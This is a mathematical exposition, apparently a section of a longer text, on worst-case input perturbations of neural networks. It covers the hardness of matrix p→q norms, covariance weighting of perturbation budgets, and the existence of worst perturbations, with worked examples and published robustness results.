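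A random plane through the origin converts the vectors to signs, with those on one side becoming +1 and those on the other −1. On average, the resulting squared objective is at least 2/π of the relaxed maximum. This gives the squared norm to within a factor of π/2, and the norm to within √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, so the method finds a perturbation that does at least about 80% of the maximum damage.

For the triangle, the squared objective is 6 − 2(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃). When unit vectors replace the signs, the best arrangement places them in a plane at 120° to one another. Each inner product is −1/2, so the squared objective is 9 and the upper bound on the norm is 3. A random line through the origin always leaves two vectors on one side and one on the other. This separates the endpoints of two edges, so the rounding step finds the true maximum norm of 2.828.

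By duality, the same guarantee holds for (2,1). Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor smaller than √(π/2) for either pair unless P = NP.

For (∞,1), there is still a gap between the hardness result and the best guarantee given here. Approximation is NP-hard for any factor below π/2 ≈ 1.571, while the semidefinite program guarantees a factor of Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but lies between about 1.676 and 1.783. Guth and colleagues quote a factor of π/2 for every pair with q ≤ 2 ≤ p, which is too low for the semidefinite program at (∞,1).

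### Other values of p and q

Outside the three exact families, the difficulty depends on where p and q lie relative to 2. If q ≤ 2 ≤ p, semidefinite programming approximates the norm to within a constant factor, as it does for the three hard pairs above.

Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010), in *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the problem within any constant factor, unless P = NP, when p ≥ q and the two are either both strictly between 1 and 2 or both finite and above 2. This includes p = q, so (3,3) is hard to approximate even though (1,1), (2,2) and (∞,∞) can be solved exactly. Bhattiprolu and colleagues used a randomised reduction to extend the result to p < q when both are on the same side of 2.

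In the remaining range, p ≤ 2 ≤ q, researchers have concentrated on p = 2. With q = 4, the perturbation has a limited length and the output norm gives large errors extra weight without ignoring the rest. Guth and colleagues analysed a simple method for this case, which scales every row of J and the top singular vector to the allowed length, tests each as a perturbation, and keeps the best. With m outputs, the result is within a factor of about 1.26 · m^(1/12) of the maximum. For a Jacobian with a million rows and a million columns, this factor is just under 4. A version of the method for arbitrary p and q has a worst-case factor of about 11 at that size.

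These guarantees are for worst-case matrices, and typical errors can be far smaller. For the greenhouse Jacobian and the pair (2,4), the temperature row gives 5.1057, while the true maximum is 5.1062.

*Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) gives a guarantee for (2,4) with a factor that grows as n^(1/8), where n is the number of inputs, and does not depend on the number of outputs, m. This guarantee is stronger than that of Guth and colleagues when m exceeds roughly n^(1.5), but weaker when the network has about as many outputs as inputs.

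*Entrywise Low-Rank Approximation and Matrix p→q Norms via Global Correlation Rounding* (2026) gives an algorithm for p < q with a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the absolute error. The error in the q-th power of the norm is at most ε times the sum of ‖a‖_p*^q over all rows a of J. Each term in that sum is the most that one output could contribute if the perturbation were chosen for that output alone. The running time is polynomial for fixed ε, but the exponent grows as ε^(−4q). For q = 4 and ε = 0.5, ε^(−4q) is 2^16 = 65,536, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

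### Jacobians without negative entries

All the hard problems above involve conflicting signs. In the greenhouse, extra heat and extra steam change the temperature in the same direction but the humidity in opposite directions, so no perturbation is worst for both outputs. If no output falls when an input rises, every entry of J is zero or positive and the conflict disappears. Under p = ∞, the worst perturbation is then (δ, …, δ) for every q. Changing the −2 in the example to 2 gives [[5, 1], [2, 3]], for which (1, 1) moves the outputs by (6, 5) and is worst for every output norm.

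For other values of p, we know the sign of each component of the perturbation but still have to find its size. When p ≥ q, substituting w_i = e_i^p makes the problem tractable. The constraint becomes a limit on the sum of the w_i, and the objective becomes concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan gave the first polynomial-time guarantee for this case by analysing an iteration from the 1970s. At a maximum, the gradient of the objective is proportional to that of the constraint. Solving this condition for e gives the update

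new e_i ∝ (Σ_j J_ji (Je)_j^(q−1))^(1/(p−1))

followed by rescaling to the allowed size. When p = q = 2, this is the standard power iteration for the top singular vector. For the matrix [[5, 1], [2, 3]] with p = 3 and q = 2, start from equal changes to both inputs. The ratio of the second change to the first goes from 1 to 0.725, 0.703, 0.701 and 0.700, where it settles. Scaled to a 3-norm of 1, the perturbation is about (0.906, 0.635), and the induced norm is about 6.364.

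Newer algorithms are much faster on large matrices. Objois and Vladu (2025), in *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time*, reduced the running time to roughly the number of non-zero entries divided by pε, where ε is the relative error. Here q is the input norm and p is the output norm. Halving the error doubles the running time, so high accuracy is still slow to reach.

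*A Fast and Accurate Algorithm for the p→q Norm* (Pirazzini and Spielman, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to s^(3/2) · log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the size of the matrix, where s is the number of non-zero entries and ε is the error. The algorithm is faster than Objois and Vladu's method when ε is below about 1/√s, which is 0.1% for a Jacobian with a million non-zero entries. In the paper's tests, it ran up to 20 times as fast as the commercial solver MOSEK. The paper mentions bounding the errors of neural networks with several outputs as one application.

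Most trained networks have Jacobians with mixed signs. Reversing the signs of whole rows and columns sometimes removes the negative entries. This amounts to measuring some outputs and inputs in the opposite direction, and it leaves the norm unchanged. This cannot work for the greenhouse Jacobian, which has one negative entry out of four. Reversing a row or column always changes the signs of two entries, so the number of negative entries stays odd.

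The fast algorithms can still give an upper bound for such a matrix if every entry of J is replaced with its absolute value. This never lowers the induced norm, because contributions that cancelled before now add up. For the greenhouse, the bound is √61 ≈ 7.81 for (∞,2), where the true value is 6.403, and √65 ≈ 8.06 for (2,1), where the true value is 7.280.

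## What does a covariance weighting do, and which covariance should be used?

The weighting matrix Σ determines how far a perturbation may go in each direction. Substituting e = Σ^(1/2)u turns the constraint ‖Σ^(−1/2)e‖_p ≤ δ into ‖u‖_p ≤ δ, an ordinary norm ball, and the linearised change Je into JΣ^(1/2)u. The entries of u are called whitened coordinates because random perturbations with covariance Σ have uncorrelated entries of variance 1 in these coordinates.

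The substitution is exact for a nonlinear network too. If the first layer multiplies its input by W_1 and adds b_1, then for the input x + e it computes

W_1(x + Σ^(1/2)u) + b_1 = (W_1Σ^(1/2))u + (W_1x + b_1)

The right-hand side is a first layer with weights W_1Σ^(1/2), a new constant term and input u. Software that searches plain norm balls can therefore solve the weighted problem if this layer replaces the original first layer.

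A diagonal Σ only changes the units in which each input is measured. Gupta and colleagues scaled every input to unit variance before training, so for their networks a diagonal matrix of variances would be the identity, and covariance weighting would have an effect only if the inputs were correlated.

Correlations tilt the feasible set. Take two inputs with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9:

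Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

For p = 2 the disc of radius δ becomes an ellipse. It reaches 1.378δ along (1, 1), where the inputs rise together, and only 0.316δ along (1, −1), where one rises and the other falls. With one output and gradient g, the largest linearised change is δ√(gᵀΣg), which gives:

| Gradient | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.414δ | 1.949δ |
| (1, −1) | 1.414δ | 0.447δ |
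| (1, 0) | 1.000δ | 1.000δ |

The perturbation that attains the weighted maximum is δΣg/√(gᵀΣg). For the gradient (1, 0) it equals (δ, 0.9δ), so the second input moves almost as far as the first even though its gradient is zero. Moving the first input alone by δ would give a weighted norm 2.294 times the limit, because the weighting penalises any departure from the usual relation between the two inputs.

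### The choice of square root

Many matrices L satisfy LLᵀ = Σ, and each gives a substitution e = Lu. For p = 2 they all describe the same feasible set, since ‖L^(−1)e‖₂² = eᵀΣ^(−1)e for every such L. The square root of this quantity is the Mahalanobis length of e.

For other norms the choice of L changes the problem. The notation Σ^(1/2) normally means the symmetric square root, but numerical software often uses the Cholesky factor, which is lower triangular. In the example they are:

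- symmetric root: [[0.847, 0.531], [0.531, 0.847]]
- Cholesky factor: [[1, 0], [0.9, 0.436]]

With p = ∞, the largest change is δ‖Lᵀg‖_1. For the gradient (1, 0), this is δ times the sum of the absolute entries in the first row of L, so the symmetric root gives 1.378δ and the Cholesky factor gives 1.000δ. The two feasible sets are parallelograms of equal area but different shape.

Each root depends on an arbitrary choice. The Cholesky factor depends on the order of the table's columns. It gives 1.000δ for the gradient (1, 0) and 1.336δ for (0, 1), although Σ is symmetric in the two inputs. The symmetric root depends on the units. If the first input is recorded in units a tenth as large, its standard deviation becomes 10 and its gradient 0.1, and the largest change for the same network drops from 1.378δ to 1.082δ. Any two roots differ by a rotation or reflection of u, which can change the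 p = ∞ answer for one output by a factor of up to √n, or 10 for a network with 100 inputs.

The case p = 1 also loses its simple interpretation. The worst perturbation still changes only one entry of u, but with the symmetric root this changes both inputs, by 0.847δ and 0.531δ. An analyst who chooses p = 1 because only one sensor is likely to fail, or p = ∞ because each sensor has its own tolerance, should therefore keep Σ diagonal.

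A misplaced transpose can change the feasible set even for p = 2. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) write the constraint as ‖Ωe‖_p ≤ ε, factor the inverse covariance as Σ^(−1) = UᵀU, and set Ω = Uᵀ. But eᵀΣ^(−1)e equals ‖Ue‖₂², so the correct choice is Ω = U. The two choices give the same constraint if U is symmetric. If U is the upper-triangular Cholesky factor of Σ^(−1), setting Ω = Uᵀ in the example gives the constraint for a different covariance, [[0.19, 0.392], [0.392, 1.81]], and the largest change for the gradient (1, −1) is 1.102δ instead of 0.447δ.

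### Moving only some of the inputs

To attack a subset of the inputs, Gupta and colleagues replace Σ^(1/2) with DΣ^(1/2)D, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each input that may move and a 0 for each that may not. They point out that solving the full problem and then setting the unwanted entries to zero would be suboptimal. Their replacement keeps the fixed inputs fixed, but it also changes how far the others may move.

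Suppose only the first input in the example may move, with p = 2. There are three candidate limits:

- The original constraint with e_2 = 0 reads e_1²/0.19 ≤ δ², so e_1 can reach 0.436δ.
- The masking rule keeps the top-left entry of Σ^(1/2), so e_1 can reach 0.847δ.
- The marginal variance of the first input is 1, so e_1 can reach δ.

If Σ describes Gaussian data, 0.436 is the standard deviation of the first input among records that have the same value of the second, and 1 is its standard deviation among all records. 0.847 has no comparable meaning. The three limits differ only when the inputs are correlated. If Σ is diagonal, each limit equals σ_1δ, where σ_1 is the standard deviation of the first input.

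The masking rule can make a partial attack stronger than a full one. For the gradient (1, −1), the full attack changes the prediction by at most 0.447δ, while the masked attack on the first input alone changes it by 0.847δ. Keeping the original constraint and setting e_2 = 0 gives a change of 0.436δ, and a partial attack defined this way can never be stronger than the full attack.

Gupta and colleagues' results for red wine, where the network predicts a quality score, show a small effect of this kind. At δ = 0.1, the mean fooling error was 0.13 when they attacked 8 of the 11 inputs and 0.12 when they attacked all 11. At δ = 0.2, the errors were 0.22 and 0.21. The masking rule could explain the difference if their Σ contained correlations. Linearisation error could also explain it, as could their choosing the final perturbation by its error relative to y rather than by the fooling error.

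### What the budget means

The feasible set depends on δ and Σ only through the product δ²Σ, so multiplying Σ by 4 and halving δ leaves it unchanged. A budget of δ = 0.1 is therefore meaningful only for a given Σ. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) normalises the matrix so that it describes only the geometry of the attack, leaving the budget to measure overall strength.

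If the perturbations are Gaussian errors with covariance Σ, the budget also has a probabilistic meaning. The squared Mahalanobis length eᵀΣ^(−1)e then follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of inputs. For p = 2, setting δ² to the 95% quantile of this distribution gives a feasible set that contains 95% of all errors:

| Inputs | δ for 95% coverage |
|---|---|
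| 1 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 11.15 |

The budget has to grow with the number of inputs because a vector of many errors has a large norm even when each error is of ordinary size. The budget also depends on p. With ten inputs and p = ∞ in whitened coordinates, a δ of only about 2.80 gives 95% coverage.

These figures help interpret a budget stated relative to the spread of the data. Gupta and colleagues standardised the inputs and used a smaller budget of 0.1 on the flight records. For ten inputs and p = 2, a budget of 0.1 with the data covariance gives the same feasible set as a budget of 4.28 with errors whose standard deviations are 2.3% of those in the data. An engineer can compare 2.3% with a sensor's specification more easily than 0.1.

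Random errors can exceed the worst case over a set containing 95% of them far less than 5% of the time. For one output and a linear network, the change gᵀe is Gaussian with standard deviation √(gᵀΣg). With ten inputs, the 95% set has δ = 4.28, so the worst case is 4.28 of these standard deviations, and a random error exceeds it about once in 53,000 cases. A 95% limit for this single output needs only δ = 1.96, whatever the number of inputs. The advantage of the larger δ is that its limits hold for every linear output at once with 95% probability.

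### Covariance of the errors

The argument for using an error covariance also holds when the errors aren't Gaussian. Suppose the input error e has mean zero and covariance Σ. The linearised output error Je then has covariance JΣJᵀ. Its variance along a unit direction v in the output space is vᵀJΣJᵀv, which is largest when v is the leading eigenvector of JΣJᵀ.

The worst-case problem with p = q = 2 has the same solution. The largest output change has size δ times the largest singular value of M = JΣ^(1/2). That singular value is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of MMᵀ = JΣJᵀ, and the output change Mu points along the corresponding eigenvector. The worst perturbation therefore moves the outputs by δ standard deviations in the direction in which random errors scatter them most.

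In the greenhouse example of the previous section, the network predicts temperature and humidity from the settings of a heater and a steam humidifier, with J = [[5, 1], [−2, 3]]. If the errors in the two settings are independent with variance 1, the worst perturbation at δ = 1 is about (0.999, −0.052), and the predicted temperature rises while the predicted humidity falls. If a shared controller gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, then

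JΣJᵀ = [[35, 4.7], [4.7, 2.2]]

with a leading eigenvalue of 35.66 and eigenvector (0.990, 0.139). The worst perturbation becomes (0.994, 0.940), both predictions rise, and the length of the output change grows from 5.39 to 5.97. Weather forecasters choose between covariances on similar grounds.

### Covariance of the data

The usual choice for Σ is the covariance of the inputs, which is much easier to obtain than an error covariance because it can be estimated from the training table alone. But two inputs can be closely correlated across records while their errors are independent. For example, long flights have long initial time estimates, but a typing error in the distance does not change the time estimate.

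Suppose these two inputs have correlation 0.9 after standardisation and the network's gradient is (1, −1), so that it responds to the difference between them. The data covariance limits the change to 0.447δ. Independent errors of equal size call for the identity matrix, which gives 1.414δ, more than three times as much. The data covariance makes the network look stable in the very direction where independent errors hurt it. An input that hardly varied during training is an extreme case. The data covariance lets it move hardly at all, although its sensor may fail as badly as any other. (If it never varied, Σ is singular and Σ^(−1/2) does not exist.)

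For a linear network with one output, weighting by the data covariance is even less informative. The worst-case change is δ√(gᵀΣg), which is δ times the standard deviation of the network's predictions across the data. The predictions of two accurate linear networks for the same quantity have nearly the same standard deviation, so the networks get nearly the same score even if only one relies on fragile differences between inputs.

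The data covariance is better suited to a different problem, that of finding the plausible nearby record that would receive the most different prediction. The perturbed record then represents another flight, so its prediction should be compared with the correct output for that flight. When an error covariance is used, the reference is the true value y.

Erdemir and colleagues tried to prove that perturbations with a small Mahalanobis length keep records plausible. They call a perturbed record consistent if a zero-mean Gaussian density, fitted to the data, is at least some threshold γ at that record. But their proof evaluates the density at the perturbation e instead of the perturbed record x + e, so it shows only that e would itself be a plausible record. The triangle inequality does give a weaker guarantee, that the perturbed record's Mahalanobis distance from the mean exceeds the original's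 by at most ε. When ε is small, a typical record therefore stays fairly typical, but the perturbed record may be implausible if the original was.

### What the weighting does to judgements of robustness

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. In their theoretical model, two classes have Gaussian inputs with a shared covariance Σ_*, and the classifier learns the data's Mahalanobis distance. The adversary pays for perturbations in the ordinary 2-norm, at a rate C. The adversary increases the expected loss by

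tr[(I + (CΣ_* − I)^(−1))²] − d

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of inputs. For a fixed total variance this is smallest when every direction has the same variance. With C = 20 and the identity as covariance it is 0.22, but for the correlated matrix in the example it is 3.05. Nearly all of the increase comes from the direction (1, −1), where a small step in the 2-norm is a large step relative to the data.

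Weighting the adversary's constraint by the data covariance removes this mismatch. Whether that is an improvement depends on which perturbations can occur in practice. If real errors can move the inputs along (1, −1), the vulnerability is real and the weighting only hides it.

The choice of Σ also affects which model is best. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, studied linear models with Gaussian inputs and no noise in the outputs. Write a² for a model's ordinary mean squared error, r for the budget and b for the dual norm of its coefficients, which is √(wᵀΣw) for a weighted 2-norm attack on a model with coefficients w. The average worst-case squared error is

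a² + r²b² + 2√(2/π) · r · a · b

This is the square of the one-output formula (the residual plus the budget times the dual norm), averaged over the data. The factor √(2/π) is the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable.

One of their examples has two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. With their parameter m set to 100 and r = 1, the true coefficients are (0.1, 1), and the attack can move the first input by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent from zero increases both coefficients in proportion to their true values. Even if it stops at the best point, halfway to those values, the average worst-case squared error is 0.91. A model with coefficients (0, 1), which ignores the first input, has an error of only 0.036. As m grows, the ratio of the first error to the second increases without limit.

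The remedy is to run gradient descent on whitened inputs, with the whitening matched to the attack. Scetbon and Dohmatob proved that this method, if stopped at the right time, comes within a factor of about 1.69 of the lowest possible worst-case error for every weighted 2-norm attack. Standardising inputs by their spread in the data does not achieve this if the input errors have a different covariance.

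Tanner and colleagues gave the data, the attack and the defence separate matrices in a model of linear classifiers, and trained the classifiers on perturbed inputs (adversarial training). When the attack was strongest in directions unrelated to the correct labels, strong enough training removed all the extra errors it caused without reducing ordinary accuracy. Greater robustness did reduce accuracy when the attack was strongest in the direction that determines the labels. A high worst-case figure is therefore easier to fix if the damaging direction carries no useful information.

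Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, compared penalties on the weights in such models. For weighted attacks, the dual norm of the attack, √(wᵀΣw) in our notation, gave a lower error under attack than the other penalties they tried, and its advantage grew with the attack budget. Their formulas have Σ^(−1) where the attack matrix of Tanner and colleagues has Σ, so copying a matrix from one paper to the other without inverting it would reverse the weighting.

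### Weights from importance or expert knowledge

A third source for Σ is a judgement about which inputs matter. Two groups used the correlation between each input and the target, but in opposite ways. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, considered a loan applicant who enters false information. A bank employee is likely to check income carefully, so their attack, LowProFool, penalises changes to inputs that correlate strongly with the target. Erdemir and colleagues, who wanted to train robust networks, allowed larger changes to those inputs.

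If two inputs have correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 with the target, LowProFool's weighting lets the second move four times as far as the first, and Erdemir and colleagues' weighting does the reverse. Both matrices are diagonal and serve a sensible aim, but neither measures how large real errors are. Importance weights can describe an adversary's incentives or a defender's priorities, and a worst case computed with them reflects those incentives or priorities.

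LowProFool changed the classifier's decision about 95% of the time on three credit datasets and 86% of the time on a fourth. In the plain 2-norm, its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as those of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest route to the decision boundary. In LowProFool's weighted norm, its perturbations were smaller than DeepFool's on every dataset, and on one they were 60% as large.

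Later work has used other measures of realism. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses four: closeness to the original record, the number of inputs changed, agreement with the distribution of the data, and restraint in changing inputs that normally vary little. Each corresponds to a different part of the constraint, and no single Σ optimises all four. A diagonal matrix of variances limits changes to inputs that vary little, a full covariance favours agreement with the data's distribution, and p = 1 with a diagonal matrix limits the number of inputs changed.

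LowProFool is designed to be inconspicuous, but by these measures *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found it the most noticeable of three attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation. It changed narrowly distributed inputs about as much as two attacks that use up a fixed budget, probably because its weights reflect each input's correlation with the target and not how much the input normally varies.

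### Erdemir and colleagues' experiments

Erdemir and colleagues (2021) compared several of these weightings directly, though on classifiers. They trained networks to detect malicious software, bad credit risks and spam accounts, and perturbed 90% of the malicious, risky or spam examples during training. The unweighted version limited the plain 2-norm. The weighted versions used the correlation of each input with the target, Shapley values (which divide a prediction among the inputs), the data covariance, or the covariance of the harmless class alone. For Windows software, they also tried an expert mask that allowed only certain inputs to change. They adjusted the size limits so that the average 2-norm of the perturbations was about equal across methods.

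The strongest test used EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in real PDF files. These changes don't follow any of the constraints used in training.

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified files | Attacked files detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Unweighted perturbations | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Covariance of harmless files | 97.83% | 92.9% |

Most of the gain comes from adversarial training itself, and the weighting adds another 5.5 points. In spam detection, the weighting's advantage was sometimes much larger. With an average training perturbation of length 1, the covariance-weighted network detected 88.8% of DeepFool's examples and the unweighted one 53.2%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, another search for small perturbations, they detected 61.9% and 52.8%. Neither attack uses a covariance, so the advantage isn't limited to attacks that share the training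 constraint.

On credit data, every weighting did better than the unweighted method against 155 examples made with LowProFool. For Windows software, the covariance of the harmless class came closest to the expert mask at all but one perturbation size. Using one class's covariance pushes perturbations towards records of that class. A regressor has no classes, but an analyst could similarly estimate separate covariances for groups such as short and long flights.

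The results are hard to interpret because each step of the search moves along the ordinary gradient and then shrinks the whole perturbation until it satisfies the weighted constraint. For a linear network with the gradient (1, 0) and the correlated Σ from above, a search that starts from zero never moves the second input. It changes the output by only 0.436ε, although the constraint allows a change of 1.000ε. The training perturbations were therefore probably weaker than the worst ones in the weighted set, and the experiments do not show how training on the true worst cases would have performed.

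The second problem concerns certificates, which are proofs that no allowed perturbation changes a decision. For the network trained without weighting, Erdemir and colleagues certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts under the unweighted constraint and 76.8% under the correlation-based one, both at ε = 0.3. But they scale the correlation-based weights so that none exceeds 1, so the weighted set contains the whole unweighted ball and should be harder to certify. The two constraints were presumably not on the same scale. A fairer comparison changes the training and keeps the constraint fixed. Under the unweighted constraint, training with the covariance of the harmless class raised the certified share from 34.7% to 43.0%.

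### Rules that a covariance cannot express

Tabular data often follow exact rules: a total equals the sum of its parts, a count is a whole number, and an arrival comes after a departure. How well correlations capture such rules depends on the kind of rule, though a common objection to covariance weighting is that they do not capture them.

The objection fails for exact linear equations. If the third input always equals the sum of the first two, the data have no variance along (1, 1, −1), and the covariance constraint allows no movement in that direction. If the relation is nearly exact, the feasible set is very thin in that direction, so the constraint captures the relation almost as well.

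Covariance weighting can miss nonlinear relations between inputs. Suppose the first input a is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is b = a². The first input determines the second, yet their covariance is zero, so Σ = diag(1, 2). At the record (1, 1), the perturbations (0.05, 0.10) and (0.05, −0.10) therefore have the same Mahalanobis length. The first gives (1.05, 1.10), where b is close to the correct value of 1.05² = 1.1025. The second gives (1.05, 0.90), where b is too low by about 0.20.

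The effect on the computed worst case can be large. If the network's gradient at this record is (1, −0.5), the weighted problem gives a change of 1.22δ. But when a rises by a small amount, b rises by twice as much, and the two effects on the prediction cancel to first order, so the linearised worst case among records that satisfy the rule is zero. The spam data used by Erdemir and colleagues contain a similar relation, since the inputs include the number of followers, the number of accounts followed and their ratio.

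For an equation like this, the analyst can build the rule into the network by perturbing only a and computing b from it. The gradient with respect to a then includes the effect through b, and Σ has to describe only the inputs that are free to vary. Inequalities need extra constraints, because an ellipsoid around a record extends equally far in opposite directions. If a count is 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 0.5 allows it to become −0.5. Ballet and colleagues clip each input to the range observed in the data, which prevents negative counts but doesn't enforce rules that involve several inputs, such as the order of departure and arrival. Linear inequalities can be added directly to the optimisation. For one output and a linearised network, the problem remains convex, but its solution no longer has a simple formula. Whole-number rules make the feasible set discrete, so gradient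 methods no longer apply directly.

The EvadeML result suggests that correlations still capture useful information. The attacked PDFs were working files, so they satisfied every rule of the format. Training with a covariance improved their detection, even though the covariance did not explicitly encode any of those rules.

Measurement errors, however, need not obey the rules. If a clerk mistypes the distance of a flight and leaves the speed and duration unchanged, the record becomes inconsistent. Requiring consistency would exclude this error from the search, although the network may receive such a record in practice. The constraint should include hard rules when the perturbed record has to pass as genuine, or when an automatic check would reject an inconsistent record before it reached the network.

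## Does a worst perturbation always exist, and is it unique?

For a network with continuous activation functions, finitely many inputs and a positive definite Σ, at least one worst perturbation exists, but it may not be unique. The linearised problem with T(x) as the reference always has at least two solutions, because replacing e with −e leaves the size of Je unchanged.

The existence of a worst perturbation needs a proof because a quantity can approach a limit without reaching it. For example, the numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on have a least upper bound, or supremum, of 1, but none of them equals 1. Gupta and colleagues rule out this possibility for perturbations with the Weierstrass theorem, by which a continuous real-valued function on a non-empty compact set reaches its maximum. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and closed. A closed set contains the limit of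 every convergent sequence of its points.

### The proof

The objective is continuous. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All these steps are continuous, so T is too. Subtracting y preserves continuity, and a norm is continuous because |‖a‖ − ‖b‖| ≤ ‖a − b‖.

The feasible set contains e = 0, so it is not empty. It is closed because the weighted norm is continuous, so if every perturbation in a convergent sequence has a weighted norm of at most δ, the limit does too. It is also bounded. In whitened coordinates, no entry of u can exceed δ in absolute value, so u has length at most √n · δ, and e = Σ^(1/2)u has length at most √(nλ) · δ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. For two inputs with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, λ is 1.9 and the bound is 1.949δ.

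The Weierstrass argument starts with a sequence of allowed perturbations whose damage approaches the supremum. Because the set is bounded, some subsequence converges. Because it is closed, the limit is an allowed perturbation. Because the objective is continuous, the damage at the limit equals the supremum.

Gupta and colleagues describe the feasible set only as "closed and convex", which is not enough to guarantee that a worst perturbation exists. The real line is closed and convex, but tanh(x) never reaches its supremum of 1 there. The missing property, boundedness, follows from their assumption that Σ is positive definite. The proof does not use convexity. If the inputs must be whole numbers, for example, a worst perturbation still exists because the feasible set is finite.

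### Strict limits and jumps

With gradient (20, 5), p = ∞ and δ = 0.4, the flight predictor's prediction can move by up to 10 minutes. If the constraint were the strict inequality ‖e‖_∞ < 0.4, the perturbation (0.399, 0.399) would move it by 9.975 minutes and (0.3999, 0.3999) by 9.9975, but no allowed perturbation would move it by 10. Under a strict inequality, the linearised problem has no solution unless J = 0, because one can always enlarge a perturbation slightly. A nonlinear network may still have a worst perturbation if it lies strictly inside the feasible set.

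A jump in the output can also prevent a maximum from existing. Suppose the prediction is 120 minutes, the true value is 117, and the airline's software replaces any prediction of 130 or more with a default of 120. As the perturbation approaches (0.4, 0.4), the error approaches 13 minutes. At (0.4, 0.4) itself, the prediction would be 130, so the software replaces it with 120 and the error is 3 minutes. If the software replaced only predictions above 130, the maximum of 13 would exist. A jump doesn't prevent a maximum if the objective takes the highest of the neighbouring values at the jump.

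If the final prediction is rounded to whole minutes, a worst perturbation still exists when the reference is fixed, because the rounded prediction can take only finitely many values over the feasible set. When the reference changes with the input, a worst perturbation may not exist. For example, if the network rounds down and the correct answer moves from 120 towards 121 minutes, the error approaches 1 minute but never reaches it, because it drops to 0 at 121.

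In all these examples the supremum is still a meaningful figure, and some allowed perturbation comes as close to it as one likes.

### Singular covariance matrices

A singular Σ can cause a more serious failure, in which the damage has no limit. One-hot encoding is a common source of singular covariances. It gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column for the record's category and 0 in the others. The columns for one categorical input always add up to 1, so their sum has no variance. The census dataset Adult, which He and colleagues use in their benchmark, has eight categorical inputs that become 99 columns. Its covariance therefore has at least eight independent directions of zero variance, so the inverse in the benchmark's formula for Mahalanobis distance does not exist for the full set of columns.

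With two equally common categories, the covariance is

Σ = [[0.25, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.25]]

The covariance matrix Σ has eigenvalue 0.5 along (1, −1) and 0 along (1, 1), so Σ^(−1/2) does not exist. A programmer might substitute the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. For p = 2 the constraint then becomes |e_1 − e_2| ≤ δ. This defines a strip that is closed and convex but unbounded, since it contains (t, t) for every t. The perturbation (t, t) changes the prediction of a linear network with gradient (1, 1) by 2t, which can be arbitrarily large, so there is no worst case.

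Writing e = Σ^(1/2)u with ‖u‖_2 ≤ δ avoids the problem. The square root exists even when the inverse does not, and here it gives the short line segment e = s(1, −1) with |s| ≤ 0.5δ. The map from u to e is continuous, so it sends the compact ball ‖u‖_2 ≤ δ to a compact set of perturbations, and a worst perturbation exists for any covariance, singular or not. The perturbation has no component along a direction of zero variance, as the previous section assumed.

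Gupta and colleagues state the problem with Σ^(−1/2), but their algorithm uses only Σ^(1/2). It can therefore run on one-hot columns with a singular covariance, and it then solves the segment version. To attack only some of the inputs, they use the masked matrix DΣ^(1/2)D. This matrix is also singular, and a worst perturbation exists in this case for the same reason.

Another common fix is to add a small multiple of the identity to Σ. With Σ + 0.0001 · I, the perturbation can extend up to 0.01δ along (1, 1). As the added term shrinks to zero, the feasible set shrinks to the segment, not the strip.

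### Physical limits

Analysts often add limits on the inputs themselves, such as a humidity between 0% and 100%. *StablePDENet* (2026), a method for training neural operators, likewise requires perturbed inputs to be physically admissible as well as within budget. If the limits are closed, their intersection with the original feasible set is closed and bounded, so a worst perturbation exists whenever the intersection is not empty. If the unperturbed record satisfies the limits, the intersection contains at least e = 0. But if a faulty sensor reports a humidity of 103% and the budget is two percentage points, no allowed perturbation brings the reading back to 100%, and the intersection is empty.

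Upper and lower limits on every input also make the pseudo-inverse version bounded. Requiring an input to be strictly positive gives a set that is not closed, but requiring it to be at least some small positive value fixes this.

### Inputs that are functions

The proof fails for a neural operator whose input is a function rather than a list of values on a grid. A function has infinitely many coordinates, such as its Fourier coefficients, so a closed ball of inputs is not compact.

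Consider sequences e = (e_1, e_2, …) whose squares have a finite sum, with the square root of that sum as the norm. Let the linearised network multiply the n-th coordinate by 1 − 1/n:

(Je)_n = (1 − 1/n) · e_n

A perturbation of size 1 in coordinate n alone gives an output of size 1 − 1/n, so the supremum over the unit ball is at least 1. Each factor is below 1, so the output for any non-zero e is smaller than e. The supremum is therefore exactly 1, and no perturbation in the unit ball reaches it. More generally, Dantas, Jung and Roldán (2019) proved in *Norm-attaining operators which satisfy a Bollobás type theorem* that an operator of this diagonal form with norm 1 reaches its norm only if some factor has absolute value 1, and then only at perturbations confined to the coordinates with such factors.

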